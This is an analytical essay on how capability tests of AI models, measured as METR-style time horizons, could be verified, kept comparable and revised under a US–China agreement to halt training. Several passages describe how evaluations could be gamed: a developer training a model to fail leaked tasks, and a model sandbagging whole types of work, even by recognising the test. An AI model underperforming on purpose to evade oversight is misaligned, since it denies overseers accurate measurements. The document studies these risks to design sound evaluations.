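Twice a year, the OPCW sends laboratories samples that may contain chemicals related to weapons. One laboratory prepares the samples and a different one evaluates the answers, and neither takes the test in that round. The participants are not told which chemicals to expect and have 15 days to report what they find. A laboratory fails if it reports a relevant chemical that nobody added to the samples. To qualify for real inspection samples, a laboratory needs three good results in a row, at least two with the top grade, and it has to keep taking the tests afterwards. When inspectors send samples away for analysis, at least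 two qualified laboratories examine them. Laboratories in the United States, Russia and China have all qualified.

The OPCW's tests of laboratories are only weakly comparable to tests of AI models, because a laboratory wants to pass, while a developer near a halt threshold wants its model to fail. The OPCW can also reveal the answers after every round, because new samples cost far less to make than new month-long tasks.

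The system suits evaluators much better. A neutral body could send several evaluation teams the same open model and the same tasks, with faults planted in the scoring code of some tasks. Teams that found the faults and reported the right score would qualify. Two qualified teams, one acceptable to each state, could then score every real test separately. A government would find it hard to dismiss a result that its own preferred team had also reached.

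### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors checking that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead face nearly the same conflict as AI evaluators. The inspectors need to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement would reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed limits, and shows only a green or red light.

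The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from 1996 to 2002 on such systems, which would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. They never put the systems into routine use. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together, using simple parts that both could examine.

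The state that owns the warhead worries that such a device will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that it will show a green light whatever is in the container. One way to reassure the inspectors is to test the device on a harmless radioactive source that both sides know well, before and after measuring the warhead. Another is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which ones to take home and dismantle.

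Both methods carry over to AI. Before and after testing a secret model, the evaluator can run an old open model whose results both sides already know. A state can also pick some tasks at random to read in full and accept the rest unseen. Random selection works less well for the computers, because nobody can verify a chip with more than a hundred billion transistors by taking apart a supposedly identical one.

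An information barrier also limits what anyone can dispute afterwards. If a test of a model gave only a green or red light, the developer's secrets would be safer, but the developer's government could not challenge a mistake in scoring a task. A halt has larger consequences than inspecting a single container, so the evaluator should at least release the number of tasks passed and keep sealed records in case of a dispute.

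### A protocol for two rivals

Suppose States A and B agree that any developer whose model reaches a one-week horizon must stop training, and they set up a neutral secretariat. They could test State A's best model like this:

1. State A, State B and the secretariat each write 30 tasks of about 40 hours, following agreed quotas for each type of work. The secretariat hires baseliners from both states and from other countries to time all 90, at a cost of $4.3 million to $7.6 million.
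2. The secretariat publishes a fingerprint of each task, including its human time, scoring code and pass mark.
3. Observers record the fingerprint of the model's weights at the company. The developer delivers an encrypted copy to the secretariat's closed facility, where the observers check that the fingerprint matches.
4. The two states draw 12 of State B's tasks and 12 of the secretariat's at random. State A's reviewers read those 24 in full. If they find nothing wrong, the 36 tasks they have not seen become the test.
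5. The secretariat runs an old open model on a few practice tasks, then the declared model on the test, then the open model again.
6. Two qualified teams score the work separately. The secretariat publishes the number of passes and seals the records.

State B's model would go through the same steps with State A's tasks and the same secretariat tasks. Across both tests, reviewers would have read 36 tasks, and replacing them would cost $1.7 million to $3.0 million. For a one-month threshold, baselines for the initial 90 tasks would cost $18 million to $32 million.

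Suppose State B wants State A's developer to stop, so State B's task authors rig five of their 30 tasks. Each rigged task takes people 40 hours, but any strong AI can do it. State A's model has a true horizon of 30 hours. There is a 94% chance that State A's reviewers see at least one of the five. In the other 6% of cases, all five enter the test, the measured horizon rises to 41 hours, and the developer has to stop when it should not. Few governments would accept a 94% risk of exposure to get that result.

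Subtler bias is harder to stop. State B could pick problems that are each legitimate but suit AI, such as optimisation problems. The quotas in the first step limit this, but negotiating them would probably take longer than any other part of the protocol.

Suppose someone at the secretariat leaks six of its 30 tasks to State A's developer before the draw, and the developer trains a model to fail them. The model's true horizon is 60 hours. On average, 3.6 of the six leaked tasks are drawn for the test, which lowers the measured horizon to 47 hours, still above the threshold. The measured horizon would fall to 40 hours only if all six were drawn, and the chance of that is 3%.

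A leak of all 30 tasks would lower the measured horizon to 17 hours, but the leak would be obvious, because the model would pass 60% of State B's tasks and none of the secretariat's. A leak of about half is the most dangerous. The measured horizon would be around 33 hours, and the model would pass 60% of State B's tasks and 30% of the secretariat's. With 18 tasks from each, chance alone could just about produce a difference that large. The secretariat should treat such a result as a reason to test the model again on new tasks, and it should divide its tasks among small teams so that no employee knows half of them.

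Suppose State A's model passes 19 of 36 tasks, which gives it a horizon of 45 hours. State A complains that the scoring code accepted two wrong answers. If State A is right, the model passed 17 tasks and its horizon is 36 hours. The secretariat has kept everything the model produced, so it can rerun the scoring code in front of both states' observers without repeating the test. If the code is faulty, the secretariat should correct it and rescore all 36 tasks, because State A has no reason to report faults that lowered its score. Showing State A the two disputed tasks would use up baselines worth $96,000 to $168,000.

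The protocol can show which of the two scores is right, but they differ by less than the statistical error of a 36-task suite, so the states would still need to agree beforehand which part of the confidence interval counts.

The protocol also cannot reliably detect a model that underperforms at whole types of work, whether because its developer trained it to or because it recognised the test by itself. Scher and Thiergart think that proving an evaluation drew out a model's full ability may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. If a model underperformed in this way, every fingerprint would match and both scoring teams would agree, but the horizon they measured would be far too short.

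### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held talks on AI in autumn 2026 but did not agree to joint testing. Their first government dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

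The two governments' descriptions differ slightly. In the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council promised it "in November". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still called it AI, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Such differences are harmless in a press release, but in a halt agreement, a similar difference over the meaning of "task" or "human time" could decide whether a company had to stop.

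Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead.

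The published terms of the September agreement and Bessent's account of the November one cover talks, warnings and military decisions. They do not mention testing each other's models, sharing tasks or halting training. The two governments could still use such talks to rehearse the protocol on an old open model, with tasks that neither side minded losing. Before either had to hand over a secret model, the rehearsal would show whether they could agree on how long the tasks take humans and how to score them.

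## How often must the suite be replaced, and can the scale stay the same?

The evaluator will have to replace tasks even in a suite that both states trust, because models learn to solve the longest ones, some leak, and others turn out to be faulty. Each replacement can change a model's measured horizon even when the model is the same.

### How long a suite lasts

A suite's measurements become unreliable well before the horizon reaches the length of its longest tasks. On TH1.1, METR trusted horizons only up to 16 hours, about half the length of the longest tasks. By the same ratio, a new suite whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon could measure horizons up to roughly twice the current one. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, the horizon would reach that limit in just under four months, and the length of the longest tasks in a little over seven.

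That figure depends on which trend continues. Using TH1.1, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023. The suite would last 3.2 months at the first rate and 4.7 months at the second. At the seven-month doubling time for the whole period since 2019, it would last about seven months.

METR's suites lasted roughly this long. METR introduced the first in March 2025 and replaced it ten months later. TH1.1 came out on 29 January 2026, and METR added the 16-hour warning 99 days (3.3 months) later. The suite's reliable limit was three times the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which should have been enough for 5.7 months from that model's release. Opus 4.5 was already about two months old when TH1.1 came out, which leaves about 3.7 months, close to the actual 3.3.

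Aiming further ahead does not always help, because trends can change. *Think Fast* measured horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then found that GPT-6 Astra came so close to solving the whole suite that the paper could only roughly estimate its horizon, at between 8 minutes and an hour.

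### Building ahead of the models

METR wrote in January 2026 that it was working on more long tasks, and it published results from TH2 almost ten months later, on 20 November. The work may have started earlier, since METR's progress report for autumn 2025 already included plans for tools to measure dangerous capabilities as they advanced. For the last six months of that wait, METR had no suite that could reliably measure the strongest models.

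If a suite takes nine months to build, the best models' horizon grows almost sixfold in the meantime. The table shows how long the tasks must be if the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

| Time to build | Useful life after release | Horizon at the end | Longest tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | none | 226 hours | 424 hours |
| 3 months | 6 months | 226 hours | 424 hours |
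| 9 months | 6 months | 718 hours | 1,350 hours (8 work months) |
| 9 months | 12 months | 2,280 hours | 4,280 hours (over 2 years) |

Nobody can time a person on a two-year task in nine months. If the trend continues, anyone trying to keep a chart current with the best models will soon have to do without human baselines for its longest tasks.

A suite for a halt agreement is easier to maintain because it only has to cover the threshold, which requires tasks of up to about 75 hours for a one-week threshold and 310 hours for a one-month threshold. If training stops when it should, the horizon stays close to the threshold, although better software around existing models could still raise it. The evaluator can then replace tasks as they leak or break, without making them longer each time.

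A horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach a work month in early July 2027. To have the suite ready by then, an evaluator that needed as long as METR did for TH2 would have had to start in mid-September 2026. Tasks of up to 200 hours would not be enough, because such a suite would be reliable only up to about 107 hours, which the best models would pass in late April. They would reach 200 hours around the end of July.

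An agreement could tie the start of construction of a new suite to the horizon. At the latest rate, the horizon grows about 6.5-fold during the ten months METR's work took, so builders should start when it reaches about 15% of the existing suite's reliable limit. For TH1.1, that threshold was 2.5 hours. On that suite's scale, OpenAI's o3 was at 2 hours in April 2025 and GPT-5 was at 3.6 hours in August. Work on TH1.1's replacement should have been under way in mid-2025, months before TH1.1 came out.

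### How new tasks change old scores

To turn its first suite into TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It then measured 14 models again. Its comparison gives both results for seven of them:

| Model | First suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
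| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR regards the new suite as an improvement, and most of the new figures lie inside the old confidence intervals. That is a reasonable standard for a chart, but under a halt agreement a revision like this could stop a company that had done nothing new. A 55% increase, like GPT-5's, would move a model from 30 hours to 47, past a one-week threshold, and would move a model at 70 hours past a 100-hour threshold.

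The new suite lowered the measured horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so a single correction factor would not convert old horizons to the new scale. In a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the seven pairs, each doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.27 doublings on the new one. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a similar factor, from 165 days to 131.

Outside readers took the faster trend as evidence that AI progress had sped up. *METR Time Horizons* concluded that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The essay considered whether METR's choice of tasks might be responsible, but found a similar acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures from November 2026 show none so far, since their 3.6-month doubling time still amounts to tenfold growth a year.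 The acceleration was therefore probably real, although the change of tasks exaggerated it for the models measured on both suites.

Even the stretched line predicts individual models' horizons on the new suite poorly. It gives 7.4 hours for Opus 4.5, where METR measured 5.3, and 2.9 hours for GPT-5, where METR measured 3.6.

At the same time, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of this is random variation between runs, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, METR tested three models with both programs, and their horizons barely changed. The comparison was good practice, but an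 agreement should go further and forbid evaluators from changing the tasks and the software in the same revision.

### How examiners keep scores comparable

In theory, human time should keep the scale fixed, since a 40-hour task takes a person 40 hours in any suite. Nguyen and Fithian compare this to the Lexile Framework, which ties scores on reading tests to something outside the test. But two tasks that take people equally long can be harder or easier for AI. METR thinks this happened with TH1.1, whose new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

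Exam boards have the same problem every year. They can't reuse a whole paper, because students would learn the questions, and a new paper may be harder than the last. Many boards therefore repeat a few old questions, known as anchors. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on everything else, the new questions are probably harder, and the board adjusts the marks. Statisticians call this equating. Boards also keep item banks, which are stores of questions of known difficulty. They often measure a new question's difficulty by including it in a real exam without counting it towards the marks.

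The same method can put two task suites on one scale. Suppose a new suite has 30 tasks that each take people 40 hours, including ten anchor tasks from the old suite and 20 new tasks. With a slope of 1, the horizon is the human time multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. A model completes six of the ten anchor tasks, which gives a horizon of 40 × 6/4, or 60 hours. It completes 14 of the 20 new tasks, which gives a horizon of 40 × 14/6, or about 93 hours.

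If the gap is real, the new tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest. Dividing 93 by 60 gives a correction of 1.56, so the evaluator treats each new task as if it took people 26 hours. When the next model completes 16 of the 20 new tasks, its horizon is 103 hours on the old scale instead of 160.

### Why equating is harder for AI

The gap in this example could easily be due to chance. The model passed 60% of the anchors and 70% of the new tasks, but with so few tasks the standard error of that difference is 19 percentage points. One model would have to attempt about 170 anchors and 170 new tasks before a 10-point difference became convincing.

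An exam board gets its precision from thousands of students, but an evaluator has only a handful of useful models. A model helps show whether new 40-hour tasks are harder than old ones only if it passes some and fails others. Models with horizons between 10 and 160 hours would pass 20 to 80% of them, while Claude Opus 4, with a horizon of 1.7 hours, would pass about 4%. At the latest doubling time, the longest horizon would grow from 10 to 160 hours in just over 14 months. Many models from the same period also share methods and training data, so the same tasks may be easy for them.

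Old models also become unavailable. METR measured only 14 of its 33 earlier models on TH1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them and partly because the oldest needed different software. It tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, because the companies withdrew them before METR switched. An agreement should require sealed copies of several reference models, or use models whose weights anyone can download.

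Anchors are an attractive target for cheating. If a developer finds the ten anchors and trains its model to pass only three, the model's horizon on the old scale is measured as 17 hours, however well it does on the new tasks. The evaluator should therefore calculate the correction from reference models and set it before testing any model whose result could trigger a halt. If a leak makes the anchors too easy, the new tasks look harder than they are and the corrected horizon is too high.

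Anchors can also become too easy without leaking. A model with a 400-hour horizon passes 91% of 40-hour anchors, so those anchors do little to distinguish it from a stronger model. This matters less if training stops at a 40-hour horizon. Losing month-long anchors is expensive either way, because the evaluator has to time people on the replacements.

Small errors build up over many revisions. If each revision adds a random error of about 20%, the typical error after ten revisions is a factor of 1.8, so a "40-hour" threshold could end up at 22 hours or 71. To limit the drift, the evaluator could lock away some tasks from the first suite and test the reference models on a few of them every few years. The evaluator could then compare the current scale directly with the original.

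### A yearly cycle

The two-state protocol described earlier uses a bank of 90 tasks. If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between yearly tests but only 1.8 times between quarterly ones, so each state should submit its strongest model every quarter. Reviewers could do their full check of the bank once a year, which would reveal 36 tasks.

Other tasks will prove faulty. In ten months, METR removed 9% of its first suite and changed another 31%, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring code had errors, or models could easily cheat. At that rate, a bank of 90 tasks would lose about nine a year and need changes to another 32. Together with the 36 that reviewers read, about 45 tasks would need replacing.

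The evaluator should replace tasks in stages, so that old and new tasks are always in use together. Writers would add new tasks to a reserve throughout the year. Each new task would go first to human testers, then to baseliners, and then to the reference models. For its first quarter or two, it would run alongside the real test without counting, as exam boards do with new questions. If it behaved very differently from other tasks of its length, the evaluator could investigate before it counted toward any company's result.

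The evaluator can publish tasks that both states have already read. Anyone could then check them against their published fingerprints and judge whether the human times were fair. But many tasks belong to families of similar ones, so publishing one could help developers prepare for the others. The evaluator should publish a family only after retiring every task in it.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the yearly cost. The estimate assumes that writing a task takes as long as doing it, that one person then tries it out, and that six people attempt it for a baseline, all paid METR's specialist rates of $200 to $350 an hour. It also assumes that ten models a year attempt 36 tasks six times each, at MirrorCode's costs of $251 per attempt for gotree and $2,600 for one of the largest programs. Finally, it assumes that the evaluator has 20 permanent staff at a Google engineer's average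 pay. The staff count is a guess, nearly twice the 11 contributors to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Yearly cost | One-week suite | One-month suite |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and trying out 45 tasks | $0.7 to $1.3 million | $3.0 to $5.3 million |
| Baselines for 45 tasks | $2.2 to $3.8 million | $9.0 to $15.8 million |
| Running ten models | $0.5 million | $5.6 million |
| 20 permanent staff | $5.8 million | $5.8 million |
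| Total | $9 to $11 million | $23 to $32 million |

Besides the permanent staff, the one-week suite needs about 14,000 hours of specialist work a year, or seven people working full time. The one-month suite needs 60,000 hours, or 30 people. The table leaves out the guarded building, the observers, and new baselines for tasks whose instructions change. Several states could easily share even the larger cost, but it would be much harder to find the equivalent of 30 full-time specialists every year without hiring from the companies under test.

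### Correcting mistakes

An agreement would have to handle errors like the one METR corrected in March 2026. A wrong setting had made METR's program penalise steep curves instead of simply finding the best fit. According to METR, this raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones.

Eleven days after METR first published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, the correction lowered it to 12 hours. Under a 13-hour threshold, training would have stopped on 20 February and could have resumed on 3 March.

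METR handled the mistake well. It recalculated the results without having to rerun any model on the tasks, put a dated notice on its public page, and explained the fault in a note, where it also tested many other ways to do the calculation. Its data and code are public, so outsiders could check the correction.

Under an agreement, the evaluator should also test its program before using it. It could generate artificial results for an imaginary model with a 40-hour horizon and check that the program returns about 40 hours. Repeating this for weak and strong models would probably have exposed the wrong setting. After a real test, a second team should reproduce any correction before a halt starts or ends because of it. Reproducing a correction to the calculation might take a few days, and training could stay paused meanwhile. Timing a faulty task again could take months, so the evaluator should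 drop it and recalculate.

The agreement also has to distinguish mistakes from choices of method. The penalty was a mistake, because the program did not do what METR intended. Giving all models the same slope is a choice, and it would have lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about another 30%. METR found that most reasonable alternatives lowered recent horizons, so a government that wanted to continue training could propose many of them as corrections. Evaluators should fix mistakes at once, whether the fix raises or lowers the horizon, and change methods only at scheduled revisions.

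### What an agreement should say

When models outgrow a suite, the evaluator can give only a lower limit on their time horizon, such as METR's "16 hours or more" for Claude Mythos Preview. Under a one-week threshold, that result doesn't show whether training should stop. Delaying the next suite can then benefit a government that wants to continue training if the agreement treats the result as below the threshold, or one that wants a halt if the agreement treats it as above.

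A fixed presumption would leave the parties less to argue about. After such a result, they would assume that horizons keep growing from the lower limit at an agreed rate, and training of stronger models would pause on the date when the assumed horizon reached the threshold. Growth from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings. Counting from 8 May 2026, the pause would have begun on 28 October at METR's 131-day doubling time, or on 3 September at its 89-day one. METR had published both figures in January, so the agreement would have to name one in advance. Both dates are before November, when METR measured a horizon of about 40 hours. The pause could still come too late, because a horizon reported as "at least 16" hours may already be 30.

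The pause would end when a new suite showed that horizons were below the threshold, so a state could prolong the pause by refusing to deliver its share of the tasks. The neutral secretariat should therefore have the right to write those tasks itself after a deadline.

The agreement also needs a rule for settling disputes over a revision. The evaluator could run the reference models on both suites and reject the new one if their horizons, after equating, differ on average by more than an agreed amount, such as 20%. The reference models must have horizons close to the threshold. On TH1.1, the horizons of the seven models in the earlier table fell by 4% on average, while those of the four strongest rose by 27%, so an average over all seven would have hidden the problem.

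If the parties still disagree, both suites should stay in use for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and the higher measured horizon should count. This is cautious, but it rewards a state that gets a biased suite adopted, so only versions the secretariat has approved should qualify. If a revision raises the measured horizon of a company's model from 30 hours to 47, the company has broken no rule. It could keep using that model but should not train a stronger one.

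### How far below the ceiling?

A suite is most useful for a halt if its longest tasks are well above the threshold, because horizons can jump, as they did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With tasks of up to 75 hours, an evaluator could say that a model's horizon was beyond 40 hours but could not tell whether it was 50 or 150 hours. Adding a few 310-hour tasks would make that possible. Governments would want to know, because a 150-hour horizon might call for restrictions on using the model as well as on training its successor.

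The extra range is expensive. A 300-hour task costs 7.5 times as much to baseline as a 40-hour one and gives only about 40% as much information about whether a model has reached 40 hours. A sensible suite for a one-week threshold would have most of its tasks between 20 and 80 hours and perhaps ten of around 300 hours. Baselining those ten would cost $3.6 million to $6.3 million.

Lowering the threshold would create some margin without requiring any 300-hour tasks. With a 16-hour threshold, a suite with tasks of up to 75 hours could still measure a model whose horizon was 2.5 times the threshold. The breakout-time argument also supports a low threshold, since it gives governments more time to react. But the best models passed 16 hours in the first half of 2026, so a halt would begin on the day the agreement took effect. Governments that doubt whether such models are dangerous would probably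 refuse to sign, or would demand exceptions for the models they already have.

A one-month threshold avoids that objection and gives companies more room to continue, but evaluators would need tasks of about 310 hours to enforce it, and the best models may reach it by July 2027. Governments that prefer this threshold should pay for those tasks before they finish negotiating. Otherwise the first result near the threshold could be another lower bound, and the agreement would depend on the date when models are presumed to reach the threshold instead of a measurement.
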